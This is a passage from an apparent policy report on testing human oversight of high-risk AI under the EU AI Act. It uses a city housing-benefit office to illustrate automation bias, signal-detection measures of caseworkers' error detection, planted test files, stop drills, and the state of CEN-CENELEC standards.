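The Joint Research Centre's results partly confirm this. The professionals' stated preferences predicted whom they chose, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers overrode the fair system in part to favour the kind of applicant they liked. However, preferences influenced choices just as much without AI, so the systems did not increase the effect of prejudice, as some researchers had feared they would. Still, both the overseers' bias and the system's bias affected the final decision.

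Selective adherence could be hard to notice in the housing office. If the software refuses two applicants because each is missing a payslip, a caseworker might phone the local applicant, assuming there is an explanation, but let the refusal stand for the applicant born abroad. She would have overridden the software in one case and followed it in the other, and could defend both decisions under the rule on incomplete documents.

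Overseers can also use a system's output in unintended ways. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in public employment agencies. Caseworkers received predictions of how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed, which were meant to direct their effort to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers revised their own beliefs in response to the predictions and changed how they worked, but not in the intended way.

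### Too little time, authority or information

Lack of time makes deference more likely. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on child protection in the United States, uses national data from 2010 to 2023 to compare places that had adopted screening algorithms with places that had not. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper attributes this to workers under time pressure falling back on the recommendation and spending their effort verifying it instead of analysing the case. This is plausible, but case statistics don't show what workers were thinking, and other changes in an agency could produce the same fall.

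A little extra effort can also weaken oversight, as can fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that loan officers in small-business lending added less to a lender's profits when they were mentally tired. That study measured profit rather than the protection of rights, but a tired caseworker probably misses payslips for much the same reason.

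Even with plenty of time, a caseworker may lack the authority to override a system. Managers of Polish employment advisers, for example, discouraged overrides. Overseers may also choose not to override a system without any order from above. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, but a working override button would not prevent unfair decisions if overseers put their employer first.

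The same professionals wanted guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the system's, had turned out well. Without such feedback, overseers learn very little from experience about a system's mistakes. For example, a caseworker may uphold wrong refusals for years, and grow more confident each year, if the families who could correct her never appeal.

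A risk score can also draw attention away from the case. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and finds that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range but noticed extreme ones. If that holds elsewhere, an error that produces an extreme score is more likely to affect the decision than an equally large error that leaves the score near the middle.

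### The signs an assessor can look for

Some failures can't be detected in any single decision. In the résumé experiment, the Black and White candidates were equally qualified, so nobody could fault a participant for choosing two White candidates and one Black one. The discrimination became visible only when the researchers counted more than 1,500 such choices. The city's assessor can find at least some evidence of the other causes in files and working records.

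| Cause | What goes wrong | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | A caseworker upholds a refusal that the documents contradict. | The missing payslip is in the file. The caseworker's reasons repeat the software's wording. |
| Selective override | Some applicants get the benefit of the doubt and others do not. | Caseworkers reverse refusals with the same defect more often for one group. |
| Lack of time | Caseworkers skip the phone call or the original documents. | Reviews get shorter and reversals rarer when the queue grows. |
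| Lack of authority | A caseworker sees the error and lets it pass. | Her notes express doubt about a refusal that went out anyway. Managers question grants but never refusals. |
| Lack of information | A caseworker has no means of recognising the error. | Applicants win disputes with evidence that no reviewer had asked for. Caseworkers cannot name the software's usual mistakes. |
| Harm visible only in totals | Each decision is defensible but the pattern is not. | Single files look normal. Error rates differ between groups. |

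Most of these signs fit more than one cause. If reversals become rarer in a busy month, the caseworkers may be short of time, or a manager may have told them to stop reopening files. The assessor has to ask the caseworkers which it is, preferably without the manager present. The remedies also differ, since more training does not help a caseworker who already knows that the refusal is wrong.

### Where oversight helped

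The largest body of favourable evidence comes from Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters find and contact candidates about vacancies. Since 2023, a recommender system has given them a list of 100 candidates for each job, which they may use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, or the system recommended, by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a lower ratio means women were under-represented.

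| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate relative to men's |
| --- | --- |
| The system's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the system's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching by themselves after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters searching further after using the list | 0.88 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

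People improved on the system at every stage, and those who used the list and then searched further did best. It probably helped that the recruiters were responsible for the final selection, that they could search the whole database instead of only accepting or rejecting what the system offered, and that the portal hid names, photographs and gender. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, could see whom they were favouring.

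The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult a job seemed, so the kind of job may explain part of the difference. The measure also compares all women with all men in the database, whether or not they suited the job. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex. For the city, the most relevant comparison is between 0.70 and 0.79, because its caseworkers review the software's output and cannot search for other applicants. That is a real improvement, but much of the gap remains.

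*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a lending field experiment in which structured disagreement between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The gains came from corrections in cases where the two conflicted, not from a more generous standard for everyone. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added more value when they collected and used "soft" information, which the model's figures do not capture. Both results support the city's plan to have caseworkers phone each household.

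Changing what overseers see may also help with bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts decided invented parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic showing how biased the AI might be against an ethnic group. With the graphic, participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the recommendations beforehand and generated the bias figures at random. The experiment therefore shows that such a graphic can change people's behaviour, but it did not test whether the graphic would help them correct a system that really discriminates.

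Wilson and colleagues instead had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they saw any résumés. This raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test is a promising and cheap training measure, but the city should not rely on it.

Officials give a fairly reassuring account of how they use AI advice. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed street-level officials and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews can reveal reasons that an experiment misses, but people are poor at judging how much they defer. In the résumé experiment, even participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices considerably when the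 AI favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs.

Overseers can also perform worse when the software improves. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier study of recruiters by Dell'Acqua, who described the effect as falling asleep at the wheel. Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had a higher-quality one. The city should keep this in mind because the supplier's correction has reduced the share of recommended refusals that are wrong from about one in ten to about one in twenty. A caseworker will now more often read a whole morning's files without finding an error.

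### Why a low override rate proves neither failure nor success

Overrides are easy to count, but an assessor needs to know how often the system is right to judge oversight from them. If caseworkers almost never depart from the software's recommendations, they may be deferring to it, their managers may have discouraged overrides, or they may be reading every file carefully and finding that the software is right. In the food assistance experiment, any departure from the chatbot's advice was a mistake for caseworkers whose chatbot was always right, while those whose chatbot was right 53% of the time needed to reject nearly half of its suggestions.

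A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. In the air passenger case before the Court of Justice, individual review rejected at least five of every six automated matches. The reviewers evidently did not just approve the matches, and they spared many travellers further attention. But the high rejection rate is also evidence that the system was very imprecise, and it does not show how many of the accepted matches were wrong. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often departed from the AI's advice, but they earned no more than colleagues without AI and still discriminated in the direction it suggested. Jobindex's recruiters did not use the automated list of candidates for 37% of jobs, and the candidates they contacted for those jobs were less balanced by gender than those they contacted when using the list.

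To interpret the rate, an assessor needs to know which recommendations were wrong and which of those the overseers changed. In hiring, it is often impossible to identify the wrong recommendations because nobody can say for certain who the best candidate was. Laux and Ruschemeier make the same point about proving automation bias in court. Errors are easier to identify in housing benefit decisions because the rules and the household's documents usually settle who is entitled. The city can therefore check whether an override was right if someone obtains the documents the software misread or never had.

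## Testing whether the oversight works

The city can test its caseworkers directly by giving them files with known answers and counting how many errors they find. A much cheaper option is to check only that they have training certificates and an override button.

### From checklists to experiments

Langer and colleagues expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to fall between these two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had adequate training and a warning about the tendency to overtrust AI, and that a stop button exists. This is quick and shows that the arrangements are in place, but it doesn't show whether anyone finds wrong refusals. An auditor can also always add another item to the list, such as a maximum length for shifts.

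Researchers can test oversight empirically by observing overseers for a set period and recording whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. They can also compare designs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on an AI agent that operates a computer for its user. People missed small but consequential errors when the display listed all the agent's steps with summaries between them, so the researchers built another interface and tested whether it helped people find errors better than the original did. An auditor with a checklist would probably have passed the original display because it let people inspect every step.

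Empirical tests need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one office may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by starting with a checklist and testing empirically if the result is unclear. This saves money when something basic is missing, since measuring overrides is pointless if caseworkers cannot make them. But the checklist result can also be clear because every certificate is in place, even though the human review may catch no errors. The seriousness of the risk is a better reason to test than an unclear checklist result. The city graded the risk to two rights as "very high" before any measures, so it should test its review even if the checklist is perfect. Walter (2023) went further in a policy brief on the AI Act, proposing an empirical test of human oversight for every high-risk application.

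### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and analyses it with signal detection theory. Psychologists use it to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a witness has seen a face before. In the housing office, the "signal" is a wrong recommendation to refuse.

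Take the 2,000 recommended refusals from before the supplier's correction, 200 of them wrong. Suppose that caseworkers in Team A overturn 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones:

| | Team A overturns the refusal | Team A upholds the refusal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal is wrong | 120 hits | 80 misses | 200 |
| Refusal is correct | 90 false alarms | 1,710 correct rejections | 1,800 |

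A "correct rejection" here means that the caseworker rightly left the refusal in place.

The hit rate, H, is 120 / 200 = 0.60. The false alarm rate, F, is 90 / 1,800 = 0.05. From these two rates an assessor can calculate sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime"), which is how well caseworkers tell wrong refusals from correct ones, and response bias (c), which is how much evidence of an error they want before they overturn a refusal. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formulas:

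d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. For Team A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9 and c is about 0.7.

The theory assumes that each file arouses some level of suspicion in the caseworker. Wrong refusals arouse more on average than correct ones, but the levels overlap because some correct refusals look odd and some wrong ones look normal. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and it is zero for a caseworker who cannot tell wrong refusals from correct ones. Response bias is the position of the caseworker's threshold for overturning a refusal. It is zero when the threshold is halfway between the averages and positive when the caseworker is reluctant to overturn, as in Team A.

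If Team A stayed equally perceptive but moved its threshold to the halfway point, it would catch about 166 wrong refusals instead of 120, but it would also overturn about 308 correct ones instead of 90. The city's leaders have to decide whether helping 46 more entitled households is worth 218 more payments to people who aren't entitled. Telling caseworkers to overturn refusals more readily changes c, while training them to read foreign payslips should improve d′.

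### Two teams with the same number of overrides

Team B overturns 10.5% of the refusals at random, including 21 wrong refusals and 189 correct ones. Its total of 210 overrides is the same as Team A's, so an assessor who only counted overrides could not distinguish the two teams.

| | Team A | Team B | A team that never overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 120 | 21 | 0 |
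| Correct refusals overturned | 90 | 189 | 0 |
| Files decided correctly | 91.5% | 81.6% | 90% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.9 | 0 | Cannot be calculated |

The share of files decided correctly is also a poor measure. A team that upholds every refusal scores 90%, almost as high as Team A, because nine in ten refusals were correct.

Wixted warns against another common mistake, testing people on only one kind of case. The test needs both correct and wrong refusals, because if every refusal were wrong, a caseworker who overturned them all without reading the files would get full marks.

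The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily in small tests. Wixted recommends a standard adjustment that replaces a perfect hit rate with (N − 0.5) / N, so nine hits out of nine count as 0.94. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally for both kinds of file. If that seems doubtful, caseworkers can state how sure they are of each decision, and the assessor can use a measure that depends less on the assumption. For the city, d′ is mainly useful for exposing a team like Team B. The city should always also report the hits and misses, because each miss leaves a household without its rent.

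### The same team, divided by group

Team A looks good until the assessor separates its hits by where the applicants were born.

| Applicants | Wrong refusals before review | Caught by Team A | Wrong refusals left | Share of the group's applications, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born abroad | 120 | 54 (45%) | 66 | 6% → 3.3% |
| All others | 80 | 66 (82.5%) | 14 | 1% → 0.175% |
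| Total | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 | 2% → 0.8% |

The review removes three fifths of the wrong refusals, which benefits both people born abroad and others. But people born abroad were six times as likely as others to be wrongly refused before the review, and afterwards they are about 19 times as likely.

Whether this is less fair depends on the measure. The ratio between the groups' rates has tripled, while the difference has shrunk from 5 percentage points to about 3. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that nobody can test how well people detect unfairness without first choosing a standard for it. Langer and colleagues also question whether a monitoring tool is successful if it detects only one kind of unfairness. The city should choose its measure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose the more flattering one.

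On either measure, the caseworkers catch fewer than half of the errors for one group and more than four fifths for the other. The assessor should conclude that the review protects the right to social assistance reasonably well and should continue, since ending it would bring back 120 wrong refusals. But the city cannot count it as a safeguard against discrimination.

Correcting the software does not solve this problem. The supplier's correction brought the two groups' error rates almost level, at 1.2% and 1%. If caseworkers still caught the same share of each group's errors, the error rates in final decisions would be 0.66% and 0.175%, a ratio of almost four to one. Most of that gap would arise because caseworkers catch a smaller share of the first group's errors. The manager therefore has to compare the groups' final decisions as well as the software's recommendations.

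False alarms, where caseworkers overturn a correct refusal, can help to explain the gap. If Team A overturns 5% of correct refusals in both groups, its sensitivity is about 1.5 for people born abroad and 2.6 for others, which suggests that caseworkers have trouble reading the foreign documents. If it instead overturns 2% of correct refusals for people born abroad and 6% for others, its response bias is about 1.1 and 0.3 respectively, so caseworkers are also demanding stronger evidence from people born abroad. A translator would help caseworkers read the documents but would not change the standard of proof they apply.

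### Planting cases with known answers

To estimate a hit rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, the city needs about 93 wrong refusals:

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 93

Since the correction, only about one in 18 recommended refusals has been wrong. To find 93 wrong refusals among real files, the city would have to re-examine about 1,700 of the year's 1,904 recommended refusals. Planting test files in the caseworkers' queue is more practical.

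Ninety-three files are enough to estimate one overall rate, but the city needs a rate for each group. It doesn't know these rates in advance, so it should plan for a rate of 50%, which requires the most files: 97 per group, or 194 for the two groups. At 45 minutes each, they take about 146 hours, which fits within the 200 hours a year that the city set aside for its ten caseworkers to practise. A gap of more than about 14 percentage points between the groups would then be unlikely to be due to chance.

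The files should contain many different errors, because 97 copies of one error would test only whether caseworkers recognise that error. Old cases in which an appeal established the correct decision are a good source, once someone has changed the personal details. The Dutch data protection authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) contains two examples that would adapt well. In one, a misplaced comma makes an amount look suspiciously high. In the other, the address field is empty because the person's address is protected.

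The city can use matched pairs to test for unequal treatment without a general theory of fairness. It would prepare two files that differ only in whether the payslip is foreign or local, and give them to different caseworkers. If caseworkers regularly grant the benefit when the payslip is local and refuse it when it is foreign, they are treating the same facts differently.

The test should resemble ordinary work. Caseworkers phone each household before a refusal, so a tester has to answer as the applicant. Otherwise, the test omits the step most likely to reveal the error. Some planted files should arrive in busy weeks. Even then, the result will probably be too favourable. The planted files raise the share of wrong refusals in the queue from one in 18 to about one in seven, and caseworkers who find errors more often may stay more alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal from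 software security, treats this added alertness as an advantage and recommends planting faults partly to keep reviewers in the habit of checking.

When a caseworker misses an error, the city needs to know where the review failed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a trial in which people supervised AI coding agents, and traces 71 instances of hidden defects through the stages of oversight. In one task, a billing program handled refunds wrongly. Testing it with a cancelled charge did not reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero and was not. Some participants had evidence that revealed a defect and still did not fix it. Their checking improved in the second round.

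*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also divides monitoring into stages. The right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If the screen never showed the original payslip, the supplier should change the screen. If the caseworker opened the payslip but mistook a monthly amount for a weekly one, she needs training.

The manager who watches the totals needs to be tested too. The city could give her a dozen monthly reports based on invented data, some with a gap between the groups and some with only random variation, and count her hits and false alarms in the same way.

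### Re-review, logs and stop drills

Planted files contain only errors that someone thought of, so the city should also have a second caseworker re-decide a random tenth of the real recommended refusals, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. These 190 or so files would include about 180 correct refusals, enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 5% to within about three points, but only about ten wrong ones, too few to estimate the hit rate well. A third person can settle disagreements, and the city must immediately correct any wrong refusal it finds.

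The assessor should examine results separately for different kinds of case. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's ICO, found that a hiring manager using automated scoring can weigh up the successful candidates' scores, profiles and answers but rubber-stamp the rejection of low scorers in the same process. An average over all candidates would make the review look moderately careful, even though the rejected candidates got no careful review.

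Some errors never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Its evidence is a small experiment with one model, which did not test any reviewers. Still, the city's caseworkers cannot correct a grant that is too low if they never see it. The city can roughly estimate how many such errors there are from the 200 recommended grants mixed into the caseworkers' queue.

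Logs provide evidence between tests with little extra effort. The ICO expects organisations to record each override with its reasons, and to write a test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests other indicators, including the typical review time compared with the time available, and the share of files in which the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the recommendation. It also holds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. It would be unfair to conclude this from a single week with four files, but it is fair over a whole year, when each of the ten caseworkers reads about 190 recommended refusals and can expect around ten to be wrong.

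The city should also practise stopping the system, in case the stop button only seems to work, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". In a drill, the manager stops the recommendations on an ordinary morning without warning the supplier. The city then measures how long recommendations keep appearing and how quickly the queue grows while caseworkers handle applications themselves. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the fallback has to last while developers repair the system.

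The opposite failure is more dangerous. If the caseworkers' screen crashes, the software might send out refusals that nobody has read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue, meant to reserve certain decisions for people, that failed an audit by its own author. The book advises running such tests in a contained environment, because a failed test on the live system becomes a real incident. The city should therefore disconnect the screen in a copy of the system that holds only invented applicants, and check whether the copy still produces refusal letters.

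### When to repeat the tests

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to test, and mention software updates and staff changes as possible occasions. For comparison, Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects monthly bias reviews from organisations that automate recruitment. A reasonable schedule for the city would be:

| Test | What it measures | When |
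| --- | --- | --- |
| 194 planted files, including matched pairs | Hit rate for each group | Before launch, then spread over each year |
| 30 planted files | Whether the hit rate has collapsed | After each retraining of the software |
| Re-review of a random tenth | False alarms and unexpected errors | Monthly |
| Log check | Review times, missing reasons, overrides by group | Monthly |
| Invented monthly reports | Whether the manager notices a gap | Yearly, and for each new manager |
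| Stop drill | Time to stop, and growth of the queue | Yearly |
| Crash test on a copy | Whether refusals go out unread | Before each new version |

Before launch, the city might decide that the review fails if caseworkers catch fewer than half of the wrong refusals in either group, or if the groups' hit rates differ by more than 14 points. Team A would fail on both counts, despite its average of 60%.

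### Is it fair to plant cases?

Planting test cases means deceiving employees, even if only slightly. The ICO lists it as an option called "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information. An open training exercise would avoid the deception, but people read more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested, so it would show what caseworkers can do rather than what they normally do. A sensible compromise is to agree the tests with staff representatives and tell all caseworkers that test files will arrive during the year, without saying which files they are.

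The risk to applicants is more serious. The city must never put an error into a real household's file, or let a refusal it knows is wrong stand, to see whether someone notices. A planted file must not trigger a real letter or payment. The 146 hours must come from the time reserved for practice, or real families will wait longer for their rent. A caseworker who hears a strange story from an applicant may also assume it is a test and take it less seriously. Caseworkers therefore need clear instructions to treat every file as real, and the planted files should be no stranger than the genuine ones.

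The results are too imprecise for managers to use them to rank staff. Each caseworker receives only about 19 planted errors, so a personal hit rate of 60% could be wrong by more than 20 points in either direction. Ranking would also encourage caseworkers to overturn anything that looked like a test. It is better to give each caseworker her own results privately and explain the errors she missed. Walter recommends this kind of feedback because it lets people learn from their past decisions. Managers should see only the team's figures, and if these are poor, they should check the workload and the screen before blaming the caseworkers.

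## Who checks the assessment, and against what standard

So far the city and its supplier have produced all the evidence. The city graded the risks, tested its caseworkers and filled in ALTAI, and any organisation that assesses itself has a reason to be lenient. ALTAI does not correct for this, because its results stay confidential, nobody can order action based on them, and a completed list does not guarantee that the system is trustworthy. The AI Act adds outside checks, but for most systems only after the sale.

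### Before the sale

The provider of a high-risk system must first carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 sets out two main routes. Under internal control, the provider checks its own documentation, design process and quality management, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Under the second, a notified body does the checking. A notified body is an independent certification organisation approved by a member state, and it can demand further tests or refuse a certificate.

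Most uses in Annex III, including public benefits, go through internal control, so the supplier of the housing software decides for itself whether its screen allows effective oversight. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their own safety laws, which often involves an outside body.

Unlike providers of other Annex III systems, providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has issued in their place. Otherwise they need outside approval. A delay in writing standards therefore means more scrutiny for a face recognition company but not for the housing supplier.

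The supplier must keep its technical documentation for the authorities for ten years, but the city has no general right to see it. A city that wants the parts on oversight should ask for them in the contract.

### After the sale

After completing its FRIA, the city must send the results to the market surveillance authority. As a public body, it must also register its use of the system in the EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Police, border and asylum authorities register in a closed section and do not have to enter the summary. Banks and insurers that must carry out a FRIA do not register as deployers, so the public may never learn what they found.

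| Checker | What it can see | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The city, using ALTAI | Its own records and whatever the supplier discloses | Change the arrangement or stop using the system |
| The supplier, under internal control | The design, test results and technical documentation | Correct the system or hold back the sale |
| Notified body, for some systems | Documentation, quality management and further tests | Refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate |
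| Market surveillance authority | The FRIA results, the documentation and, under strict conditions, the source code | Order corrections, or take the system off the market |
| Bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents that the Act requires | Use them in an investigation, or ask for a technical test |
| Applicants and the public | The database entry and the city's explanations | Complain to the authority or go to court |

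Article 77 covers the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Under the 2024 text, these bodies could demand documents they needed for their work directly from a provider or deployer. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment sends their requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain any missing documents. Companies then deal with one office, but an equality body investigating wrong refusals has to wait for another authority, which may have more urgent work. The equality body's powers under other laws do not depend on Article 77.

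None of these checkers has to examine the quality of a FRIA. The market surveillance authority receives the results, but the Act does not require it to approve them, grade them or reply. Data protection law is stricter. If a data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority then normally has eight weeks to give written advice.

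The penalties are also uncertain. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of a deployer's duties under Article 26, but not for breaches of those under Article 27. National law has to set the penalties for the latter, and each member state decides how far it can fine public authorities. A city that wants a serious opinion on its FRIA will probably have to arrange one itself, for instance by exchanging assessments with another city, as a simple version of Canada's peer review.

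### How a harmonised standard works

Whoever checks an assessment needs specific criteria, but the Act's wording is broad. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch. A harmonised standard is supposed to fill in such details. The Commission requests one from the European standards bodies, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the text, and the national bodies collect comments in a public enquiry and vote. The Commission then assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

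From then on, if a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), though they can still find otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary.

According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, the presumption of conformity covers Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system itself, but not the deployer's duties in Articles 26 and 27. The supplier may one day be able to cite a standard for its override function, but the city will have no such presumption for the time it gives its caseworkers or for its fundamental rights impact assessment.

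The European Commission's checklist for assessing draft standards has the same limit. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that tests in a standard should be reproducible and that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. These criteria work well for a stop button but less well for a caseworker's review, which depends heavily on competence and resources.

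### The drafts in late 2026

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, including risks to rights | Draft of May 2026, sent out for enquiry |
| JT021026 | Impact assessment for fundamental rights | "Pre-draft" in October 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Ballot on the draft ended in February 2026 |
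| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on AI impact assessment | Published in 2025 |

Many descriptions still place human oversight in the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft), and the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) listed it there in February. The committee has since split the document. By May, Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Oversight moved to Part 3, and the German standards body, DIN, published that draft in August (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The risk management draft from May still refers to Part 1 by its old title, so a supplier that follows the reference will open the wrong document.

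The two ISO/IEC documents are international guidance that can help an organisation structure its work, but they give no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission has rejected another international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's quality management duty, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's.

The planned standard on rights impact assessment would be the most useful one for the city. AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights* contains little more than the standard's title and stage of development. In September 2025 the standards bodies postponed new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). That request does not cover Article 27, so the standard may be delayed.

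The committee is late and has shortened its process. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the final vote. The committee would then address the enquiry comments in the next version. A disability group that finds a serious flaw might therefore see it published first and corrected later. The enquiry can still stop a draft. The one on quality management failed in January 2026 after drawing 1,288 comments.

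### What the oversight draft would make testable

DIN sells the oversight draft from €105.20, but the table of contents is free. It lists clauses on how quickly an overseer must be able to react, on overload, and on what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible. Separate clauses cover disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and bringing the system into a safe state. An inspector could test all four functions on the housing software in an afternoon, for example by overriding a refusal and checking whether the payment goes out.

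Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which would partly answer the complaint that nobody can prove an overseer's awareness. Judging by the page numbers, the clauses on awareness and testing together take up less than a page, which suggests modest aims. Without the text, nobody can tell whether a supplier must reach a particular result or only run some test and file it.

The draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The caseworkers' review does not clearly fit any of these categories, because caseworkers decide each refusal before it takes effect. For remote biometric identification, the draft adds clauses on technically preventing unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent of each other. A similar technical block would suit the housing software, where the worst failure is a refusal sent without a caseworker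 reading it.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) would let an inspector test the supplier's reasoning more than its result. The supplier has to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels. Suppose the housing supplier decided that an overall error rate below 3% was acceptable. Its original system, at 2%, would pass, although it wrongly recommended refusal for 6% of applicants born abroad. An inspector could confirm that the supplier had a criterion and met it. A five-page annex on fundamental rights discusses how to set such criteria and may well steer suppliers away from this one, but it is not binding.

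### Can a technical standard settle a question of rights?

Harmonised standards and the CE mark come from product safety. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU had never before used them to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how hot a kettle's handle may get, but they have no special authority to decide how many more wrong refusals people born abroad should have to bear. A court would decide that under discrimination law anyway.

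Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies push for permissive AI standards while civil society is outnumbered and short of money. The group based its investigation on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in AI standard-setting. According to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025), it counted 143 committee members, 55% of whom represented companies (54) or consultancies (24).

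The European Commission replied with a 2025 survey of the committee, in which more than half of respondents were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants, because companies alone account for only 38% of the first count. The survey is not decisive either, because 49 of the 195 eligible people did not answer, which could be enough to reverse the majority. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, since an employee whose company pays for them to attend every meeting can do more than a volunteer who attends two a year.

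The Commission also considers it reasonable for industry to play a central role, because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the result. It helps fund the participation of consumer, environmental, trade union and small business organisations. ETUC, for example, receives about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards. The Commission concedes that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

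The third complaint is about public access. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission applies the second ruling only to standards already cited in the Official Journal. Agendas, minutes and working papers are not public, and the committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. ETUC points out that anyone in a member country may comment during the public enquiry. By then, however, the committee has made most of its choices.

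The risk management draft prescribes a procedure and leaves the acceptable level of risk open, so defenders of standards can rightly say that it settles no question of rights and that the committee is not legislating. But someone still has to choose the level, and under internal control the supplier chooses it and then checks its own choice. The procedure makes that choice visible, which is of some use if an authority later asks for the file.

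Legal certainty is a better argument for standards. Without them, a small supplier has to guess what "effective" oversight means, and it may guess badly or spend money on lawyers. The oversight draft should help, since whether a function reverses a decision is a technical question. The problem arises when a supplier treats compliance with those clauses as proof that the system respects rights.

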